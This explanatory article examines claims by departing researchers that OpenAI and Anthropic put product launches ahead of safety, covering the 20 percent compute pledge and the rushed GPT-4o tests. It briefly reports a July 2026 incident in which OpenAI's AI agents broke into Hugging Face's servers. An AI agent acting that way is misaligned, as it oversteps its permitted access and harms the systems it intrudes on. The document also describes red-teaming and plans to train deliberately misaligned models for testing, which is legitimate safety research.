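# The charge by departing researchers that frontier AI labs put products ahead of safety

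## What the charge says, who has made it and how its support is judged

When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Leike also said he had disagreed with the company's leadership over its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Since then, others leaving OpenAI and its competitors have similarly charged that shipping products, earning revenue or beating rivals took priority over safety work.

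OpenAI rejects the charge. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who took pride in the company's record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems". In October 2026 the company responded to another resignation by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

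### Frontier labs and safety work

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training, running and studying these models takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", and teams inside a lab compete for it. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work.

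The dispute is over whether commercial pressure displaces safety work at these companies, and how much. Nobody seriously disputes that the pressure exists. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have presented their company as the more safety-minded of the two, yet by September 2026 both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's possible valuation at close to $2 trillion.

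Safety work here means research on keeping models under control, testing before release, safeguards in products, and the reviews that can delay a launch. Some of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. Other safety staff work on current products, for instance by stopping a chatbot from writing malware or giving instructions for a bioweapon. The two kinds of work overlap. Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers who were worried about future ones.

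Still, a lab can shrink its long-term research while hiring more people for product safeguards, so a critic who says "safety" has lost ground and a spokesperson who says it has grown may both be correct. People outside the labs also disagree about how much the long-term research matters. Goldman names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent researchers who consider the focus on AI as a threat to humanity overhyped. Someone with their view could see a cut in that research as sensible budgeting.

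### From a trained model to a launch

A lab takes several steps between finishing a model's training and releasing it to customers, and commercial aims could interfere with any of them. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, described OpenAI's steps in April 2025.

Staff first run safety evaluations, which are sets of tasks designed to show whether the model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its written policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what must follow from the results. The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, a model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models become.

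A test of this kind can easily understate the danger, because a model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still know a good deal about them. One remedy is to train a copy of the model further in a risky field, such as bioengineering, and test that. This takes extra time and compute, so it is an obvious step to cut when a launch is close.

An outside organisation, such as the independent nonprofit METR, may then do its own evaluation if the lab gives it access. Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

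At OpenAI, a committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evaluations and decides which protective measures a model needs. The Safety and Security Committee, which ranks above it, makes recommendations to the company's full board. Chief executive Sam Altman was an original member of the higher committee, but in September 2024 OpenAI said that he was no longer on it and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, would chair it. Outsiders can see very little of this internal review. The 2025 framework did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and one former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

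The lab then publishes a system card, a safety report describing the tests and the known risks. OpenAI had committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publishing such results alongside its frontier models. The card is the part of the process that the public sees, so a missing or late one is the easiest irregularity for outsiders to spot.

The last step is the decision to release, which the company makes itself. When Obsolete described the process, American developers were working under voluntary commitments that they could break without real consequence. Safety work continues after launch, in OpenAI's case by design. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases systems in steps and improves safeguards as problems appear.

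Money or rivalry could interfere at several of these steps. A lab can give too few resources to the research that should come before the model. A fixed launch date can cut testing short, and a manager can waive a review or break up the team that would have insisted on one. After launch, a product team that wants more users or more advertising can loosen the safeguards. A competitor's announcement can bring the whole schedule forward.

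### Four different claims

Leike's sentence is memorable partly because it holds several accusations at once. They need separating, since evidence for one may do nothing for another.

Testing the claim that safety teams had **too few resources** requires a record of what the lab promised and what the team received. The obvious case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recounts that OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, and that Leike later described it as "struggling for compute". Proof of a shortfall would show that OpenAI broke its promise, but to show that products caused the shortfall, one would also want to know where the compute went.

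The charge of **too little time** depends on when the testers got the model, when the company launched it, and which of the planned tests they had finished by then. The length of the testing period alone is weaker evidence than it appears, because automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson replied that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Both statements could be true, and checking whether the shorter testing was still rigorous would require a list of completed and abandoned tests.

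An accusation of **rules not followed** should be the easiest to check, since it needs the text of the rule in force at the time and an act that broke it, but people argue about whether the rule applied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying that none was due because the model was not a frontier model. Companies can also change the rule first. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that month, the former safety researcher Steven Adler said he was "overall happy" to see the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test specially trained copies of its models. The change may well deserve criticism, but calling it a breach of the new rule overstates the case.

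The claim of **wrong motives** is the hardest to establish. Proving it takes messages or minutes from the time in which decision-makers gave commercial reasons, or a long run of decisions that no innocent explanation fits. Jacob Coxon raised a further complication on leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan reports Coxon's view that staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. If Coxon is right, people at Anthropic are hurrying for the sake of safety as they see it, rather than out of greed, though the effect on testing could be the same.

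### Levels of support

Statements by departing staff vary widely in how much evidence supports them. Four levels are enough to sort them. Suppose someone leaves an imaginary lab that has just launched a model called Heron.

- *Bare assertion*, a judgement with nothing attached that anyone could check: "They rush everything."
- *Named example*, which identifies a particular event, product or decision: "They launched Heron before we had finished the bioweapons tests."
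- *Figure or document*, meaning a number, date or written record that others can examine: "We got Heron on 3 March and it launched on the 7th; here is the schedule."
- *Independent confirmation*, from someone with separate access to the facts: an outside evaluator who also worked on Heron says, "We had four days too."

The levels grade how well a statement is supported, not whether it is true. A bare assertion can be accurate, and an employee bound by confidentiality may be unable to offer anything better. Ten newspapers repeating one resignation letter count as one source. An admission by the company counts as strong confirmation, because the company had a strong incentive to deny it.

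It also matters which part of a statement the second person confirms. Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with some of Coxon's posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate is good evidence of what senior safety staff at Anthropic believe, but it has no bearing on whether anyone there cut a test short. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which is much closer to the charge.

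### Who has made the charge

Researchers can leave a lab without accusing it of anything. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, announced his departure the same week and said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other in February 2026. Those two exits alone are not a testable claim about safety.

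Most of the people who complained had worked on safety, though at different distances from the decisions they criticised. David Robinson was close to those decisions. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report, he led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Mrinank Sharma ran the safeguards research team at Anthropic, but he did not specify why he was leaving, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked his resignation letter for its vagueness.

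Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI both guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Coxon researched how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and did no safety work. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler's warning covered the whole industry, not only his former employer.

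OpenAI dismissed three of the people in the table, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) dates the first news of the dismissals to 1 October and the researchers' open letter denying the accusation to 8 October. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

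The dates below are those of the public statement, or of the first report of it where the exact day is uncertain.

| Person | Lab and job | Safety work? | Date | Main complaint | Exit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of alignment | Yes | 17 May 2024 | Safety came second to products | Resigned | Goldman and Kahn |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | Yes | 26 August 2024 (left in April) | The company was pushing safety-minded staff to the margins | Resigned | Goldman |
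| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior advisor for AGI readiness | Yes | October 2024 | No lab is ready for AGI; limits on what he could publish | Resigned | Obsolete |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher | Yes | 28 January 2025 | Labs are taking a risky gamble with humanity | Resigned | Fortune |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | Yes | 9 February 2026 | Values often fail to govern actions | Resigned | Entrepreneur |
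| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | Partly | 11 February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Resigned | SiliconANGLE |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI, training researcher | No | 8 September 2026 | Both labs care more about winning the race than about safety | Resigned | Huamani |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, led transparency work | Yes | 3 October 2026 | Too little care in a sprint from launch to launch | Resigned | The Express Tribune |
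| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI, safety researcher | Yes | 8 October 2026 | Lost his job over contact with METR that was part of it | Dismissed | ABC News |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, safety researcher | Yes | 8 October 2026 | The firings discourage open disagreement about safety | Dismissed | ABC News |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety researcher | Yes | 8 October 2026 | Fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests | Dismissed | ABC News |

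William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, does not quite fit this list. In August 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to the senator's AI safety bill, SB 1047, "do not seem in good faith". The letter concerned the company's lobbying, not its handling of any model.

Nine of the eleven people in the table left OpenAI, and Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely escaped this kind of criticism before Coxon. This could be because OpenAI has behaved worse or because its critics are more willing to speak in public, and the number of resignations doesn't show which. A lack of public resignations doesn't show that a company has behaved well, either. In April 2025, reporters at Fortune, rather than departing staff, accused Google of breaking its commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

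## Computing power promised to safety research

Jan Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X on 17 May 2024, the week OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o. Most of what he wrote concerned attitudes and priorities, which outsiders can't inspect. But he also complained about compute, and ten months earlier OpenAI had publicly promised a specific percentage of its compute to safety research.

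### Leike's thread

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*, Leike joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do safety research on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people. He wrote that his long disagreement with the company's leaders had reached a "breaking point". He thought OpenAI needed to devote much more bandwidth to preparing for and securing the next generations of models, and he feared that it was on the wrong track.

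Leike wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research increasingly hard to do. He called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor" before making his remark about shiny products. PYMNTS also quoted his demand that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company". Goldman and Kahn reported that he ended by telling the remaining staff he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

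Leike's remark about compute was the only one a third party could check, since labs budget compute and can work out which team used which chips and for how long. But he gave no number, and "sometimes" allows for periods when his team had enough. His complaint about processes could have been just as checkable if he had named a review that the company skipped or cut short, but he didn't. Claims about culture and priorities are even harder to check, because two honest employees can sit through the same meetings and disagree about them.

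Leike also didn't say where the missing compute had gone. He may have believed that it went to ChatGPT, and his lines about compute and "shiny products" appear close enough together that readers could easily infer that accusation.

### Why alignment research needs compute

Unlike some alignment research, the Superalignment team's plan needed a lot of computing power. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected the wider field to automate designing and running experiments, while his team would concentrate on automating the harder judgements, such as which direction to pursue and what to try next.

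Building the first automated researcher would take a lot of compute too. The team planned to use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. It wanted to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to find out whether its tests would catch them. All of this involves training models or running them many times, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

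*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research covers the experiments and training runs that produce stronger models, while the customers' share runs existing models to answer their requests. In Gan's model, giving safety research more compute either worsens service for customers or delays the next model. A safety team short of compute may therefore be losing it to the development of the next model rather than to products already on sale.

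It is also hard to decide what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a standard form for labs to disclose how they use their compute. In their made-up example, 64 percent goes to capability research, 21 percent to customers, 4 percent to automated monitors that look for misuse, and 4 percent to research that doesn't make models more capable, while 7 percent sits idle. They count a project as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. A lab with a looser definition could report a much larger safety share for the same work.

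### The 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down the same page, it repeated the figure, added the words "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as superintelligence alignment.

"Secured to date" seems to base the pledge on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but many readers took it differently. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute that the company "has secured over the next four years". Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The word "secured" is also vague. Some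 labs mostly rent their computing capacity from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the word could cover contracts for chips that were not yet running.

It was also unclear whether all of the compute would go to the new team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute".

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute in the first year and the total doubles every year, to 200, 400 and 800. The table gives the share of each year's total that goes to the promised research.

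| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of everything, as the total grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 percent of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 20 percent of a single year's compute at the July 2023 level, spread over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The research could get as few as 20 units over the four years or as many as 300, and either amount could arguably be called "20 percent".

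Doubling may well understate the actual growth. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute about triples each year. Capacity may not grow at the same rate as spending, but if the total tripled annually, the middle reading would end at 0.7 percent and the lowest at 0.2 percent. OpenAI never published a schedule, so it could also have kept to the wording of its promise while delivering almost nothing until the fourth year.

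### What the team received

Four days after Leike's thread, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never delivered it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team received nothing close to 20 percent, even measured against the company's July 2023 capacity.

The sources said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that the team's allocation fell far below the promised level each time. Between budgets, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, meaning extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but the sources said leaders routinely turned the team down. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and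 OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The roughly 25 people on the team still got some research done. In December 2023 they published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one source, though, the lack of compute blocked their more ambitious ideas.

The same source said that nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The team, like readers of the announcement, evidently didn't know how much compute it had been promised.

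Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five backed Leike's account and said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work after it failed, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If these sources are right, office politics may explain much of the decline. A sixth source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI was giving the team too little compute even when the pledge was new. Neither account shows that the compute went to products instead.

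Kahn's report contains no internal document and no figure for what the team received. All the sources were anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which was reasonable because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company reclaim equity from former staff who criticised it. They had also lost a budget fight, and probably no research team at a frontier lab thinks it has enough chips.

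Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered on 6 April 2026. In passages quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that its share was between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. Tech Brew repeated the estimate without adding a new source, and some of the four may have been among Kahn's sources in 2024.

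One researcher told The New Yorker that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". An hour on an old chip yields less computation than an hour on a new one, so Dean and Larsen want labs to convert all their chips to a common unit. If the 1 to 2 percent is a share of chips or hours, the real share of computing power was even lower.

The first column of the table applies because the team existed for less than a year. An allocation of 1 to 2 percent is far below 20 percent and also below 5 percent. But if OpenAI's total compute was tripling each year, the 5 percent on the lowest reading would have shrunk to about 2 percent of the total by May 2024. Someone defending the company could argue, at a stretch, that it had almost kept its promise or that most of the compute wasn't due yet.

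The New Yorker's account of Murati's reaction makes this defence hard to believe. When Leike complained to her, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had no reason to say that if she thought OpenAI was on schedule under a modest reading of the pledge. Leike told the magazine that the initiative had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

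The magazine also reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for activities that made money. If true, this would connect the shortage directly to products, but OpenAI disputes the claim.

### OpenAI's answers

In his first response to Leike, Altman wrote, "He's right we have a lot more to do," and said the company was committed to doing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with a longer joint statement on 18 May.

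In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, which Brockman posted on X, he and Altman defended the company's record. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI, called for international governance of it before such calls were popular, done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely, and adopted the Preparedness Framework. They expected the future to be harder than the past and didn't yet know when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", but said "it's ok" if this delayed launches.

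Neither reply mentions compute, so neither answers the one complaint in Leike's thread that OpenAI could have settled by giving a figure. Kahn thought the joint statement pointed to a change of approach, with much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was currently building and less on theoretical work for future models. That would be an explanation, because a company that had lost faith in a line of research would naturally give it fewer chips. But Altman and Brockman didn't offer that explanation, and wrote instead that OpenAI would "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales".

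On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the company had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across OpenAI, not just for a specific team. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman likewise promised "at least 20%" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

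Kwon and Altman had a point about the teams. The 2023 announcement said that many of them would contribute, so a small allocation to Superalignment doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. Their argument about the purpose was weaker. OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and on the same page it described the new team's work as an addition to its work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT. If any safety work counts, the filters and abuse monitoring that a commercial chatbot needs anyway could use up much of the 20 percent. In his answer on the pledge, Kwon didn't give a figure for what safety was receiving at the time or name the other teams that had been sharing the compute.

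### What Anthropic reported in 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had taken about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI systems took about 12 percent.

Anthropic's 6 percent isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 20 percent because Anthropic's figure leaves out the compute that serves customers. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, research and development of both kinds takes 68 percent of all compute, so 6 percent of that would be about 4 percent of the whole. If Anthropic's real split is anything like this, its safety share in that week was well below the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge and probably above what the Superalignment team got.

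It is also unclear what the right share would be. Training the largest models takes so much compute that a well-supplied safety programme could look small beside it. Gan estimates that, in his baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk is lower to begin with. These results depend on his assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, but they suggest that the size of the share could matter a great deal.

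Anthropic's estimate covers a single week, and the company produced it itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures using internal data. It also described its methods so that other labs could measure the same things. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs log every job, publish the totals as often as every two weeks and have an auditor check them. Such a log for OpenAI between July 2023 and May 2024 would show how much compute the team received and who got the rest.

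### How well the evidence supports the two claims

Leike cited compute as a specific example, and other sources have since independently confirmed his claim. About half a dozen people described the same shortage to Kahn within days, and four people gave The New Yorker a figure in 2026. This confirmation is limited because the sources were anonymous insiders, the two groups may overlap, and nobody has published the allocation records. But OpenAI has had several good opportunities to provide a better figure, and it gave none when five senators asked directly. The Superalignment team very likely got far less compute than OpenAI had led people to expect. It is less certain that the company broke the literal terms of its pledge, and the claim that products took the compute rests on the researchers' belief, which is disputed.

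The thread gave no evidence for its claim about culture. The shortage of compute gives the claim some support, since OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down a safety team, but a single budget can't establish the culture of a whole company. Altman's "he's right" comes closest to an admission, but he was agreeing that there was more to do, not that safety had come second to products.

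## Launch dates and the time left for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days before Leike posted his thread. He complained about the company's safety processes without naming one. Two months later, a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal described one that had gone badly. Staff said OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a week. A representative of the team that ran the tests agreed that they had taken a week, but disagreed with the staff about whether that was enough.

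### Why testing takes time

In the quickest tests, a program sends the model a fixed list of dangerous requests and scores the answers. With enough compute, thousands of these tests can run overnight. But they only find problems that somebody thought of in advance, and single questions poorly imitate a user who talks to a chatbot for hours.

Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what it can be made to do, is slower. A biologist may need days with a model before knowing which questions are worth asking. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited outsiders whose fields included chemistry, biology, psychology and persuasion. It asked them to explore the model's abilities, look for new kinds of risk and attack the safeguards while staff were still improving them. OpenAI also has its own specialists spend "significant time" talking to each new model before launch. It uses these sessions, which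 it calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the automatic tests miss.

Other questions can only be answered by studying people. Whether a chatbot can change someone's mind, or help a beginner do something dangerous, depends on what the person does with its answers. Testers have to recruit participants, brief them, watch them work and grade the results, ideally comparing them with a second group that doesn't have the model. Adding computing power doesn't shorten the time participants need to do the tasks.

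Testers can start before training ends by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model that labs save as they train it. But later training may add abilities or weaken the model's refusals, so testers have to repeat the important tests on the version that customers will get, which exists only once training is finished.

Suppose the makers of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, expect to finish it on 1 March and launch it on 31 March. The automatic tests take two days and a biology trial with volunteers takes twenty, which leaves about a week to fix any problems they find. If training overruns by two weeks and the launch date doesn't change, there is still time for the automatic tests but not for the trial. The lab can run the trial on an old checkpoint or launch without the result. Because testing comes last, the whole delay comes out of the time for testing, even if nobody at the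 lab decided that safety mattered less than the launch.

### The week before GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old, according to the Post. Three people told the paper that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers finished in a week despite complaints from employees. Many staff expected the model to pass but were still dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

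OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's sources said.

On 27 September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees were complaining of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). Four days later, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that several sources had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. One source said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments of GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, despite the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date couldn't move. By the launch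 the testing was neither quite finished nor fully verified, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

Neither article gives the day testing started. The week and the nine days may well be the same period, since 13 May was a Monday and nine days ending the night before would cover one working week and the weekends on either side. But the Post was writing specifically about the tests for catastrophic risks, while the nine days may have included other safety work.

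Google held its annual developer conference, I/O, on 14 May. Kahn and colleagues' sources said that OpenAI knew Google would announce new AI features there and chose 13 May to draw attention away from them. OpenAI denied this and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what its preparedness team told the Post, because if readiness had set the date, the obvious response to a shortage of testing time was to postpone the release. The team's representative said he had realised by April that testing time would be tight, and that the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

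### OpenAI's defence of the week

The same representative gave the Post the most detailed defence of the testing. He said his team had the full support of top executives and that a week was enough to complete the tests. In the weeks before the launch, the team had done "dry runs" so it could start as soon as the model arrived, and it had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This preparation answers part of the criticism, because it left more of the week for the tests themselves.

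He had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. But the test results could change which version OpenAI released on 13 May and were not expected to change the date. The fallback also couldn't protect against dangers that would have taken testers three weeks to discover.

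The representative conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that staff had found the launch stressful. She added that the company had run extensive internal and external tests and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue safety work. She also said it had committed to giving the process more time in future.

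Most of the details come from people who did not give their names.

| Detail | Who gave it | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic-risk tests took one week | Unnamed staff, and the preparedness team's unnamed representative, in the Post | Agreed, but said the week was enough |
| Party invitations went out before testing began | Unnamed people, in the Post | Held's published statement doesn't address it |
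| Safety teams had nine days and worked 20-hour days | One unnamed source, in Kahn and colleagues | Disagreed with "many of the characterizations" in the article |
| OpenAI chose the date to pre-empt Google | Unnamed sources, in Kahn and colleagues | Denied it |
| Safety work at OpenAI was rushed to meet shipping dates | William Saunders, who left in February 2024 | Held denied cutting corners on GPT-4o |
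| Safety processes came second to products | Jan Leike, who left in May 2024 | Altman agreed that there was "a lot more to do" |

Neither named researcher described the GPT-4o tests first-hand. Saunders had resigned about three months before the launch, and Leike's thread doesn't mention the tests. The claim that they lasted a single week is still well supported, because the company's own tester confirmed it. The claim about Google comes from people Kahn and colleagues describe only as familiar with the launches, although the dates make it plausible.

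### The disputed persuasion score

The Preparedness Framework then covered several dangers, including persuasion, meaning how well a model can convince people to change their views or do something. A source told Kahn and colleagues that after the launch, a safety researcher at OpenAI found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told coworkers that the model might deserve a "high" rating instead of the "medium" it had received.

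OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) says the company can deploy only models that score "medium" or below once their safeguards are in place, so a "high" score would have blocked GPT‑4o's launch.

OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the method of the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk. That may be true, since persuasion is hard to measure and a new test can easily be worse than an old one. But the public could not check, because the report of the later result relied on a single unnamed source and OpenAI did not explain the flaw in its reply. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because people who have been talked into a false belief by a chatbot are unlikely to report it.

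Researchers were still arguing about the score after the model was in use. A longer testing period might have brought out the disagreement before launch, when a "high" score would still have meant a delay. The system card is dated 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Until then, outsiders could use the model but couldn't read the full account of its tests.

OpenAI has since changed the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework of April 2025 could allow OpenAI to release even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

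### What Saunders told the Senate

William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, much of that time under Leike, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) credited the company with pioneering parts of the testing for dangerous abilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He believed there was a real risk that it would miss important dangers in future systems. In his spoken testimony, he changed the phrase to "speed of deployment over rigor", according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2024) in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

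Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Saunders whether AI companies reward safety work or speed. Saunders said that OpenAI often set a release date and began telling customers it would ship by then before deciding how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". He blamed the enormous incentive to be seen as the leading AI company.

This describes the same squeeze as in the Heron example, except that salespeople have also promised customers a date, so a tester who asks for two more weeks is asking the company to break its word. Saunders didn't name a model, a customer or a test that the company had dropped, so by the scale used earlier his statement is still an assertion, even though he made it under oath. Dated messages to customers and dated test plans could settle it by showing whether the promise or the test plan came first. The GPT-4o launch, which happened after he left, also fits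 his account quite well.

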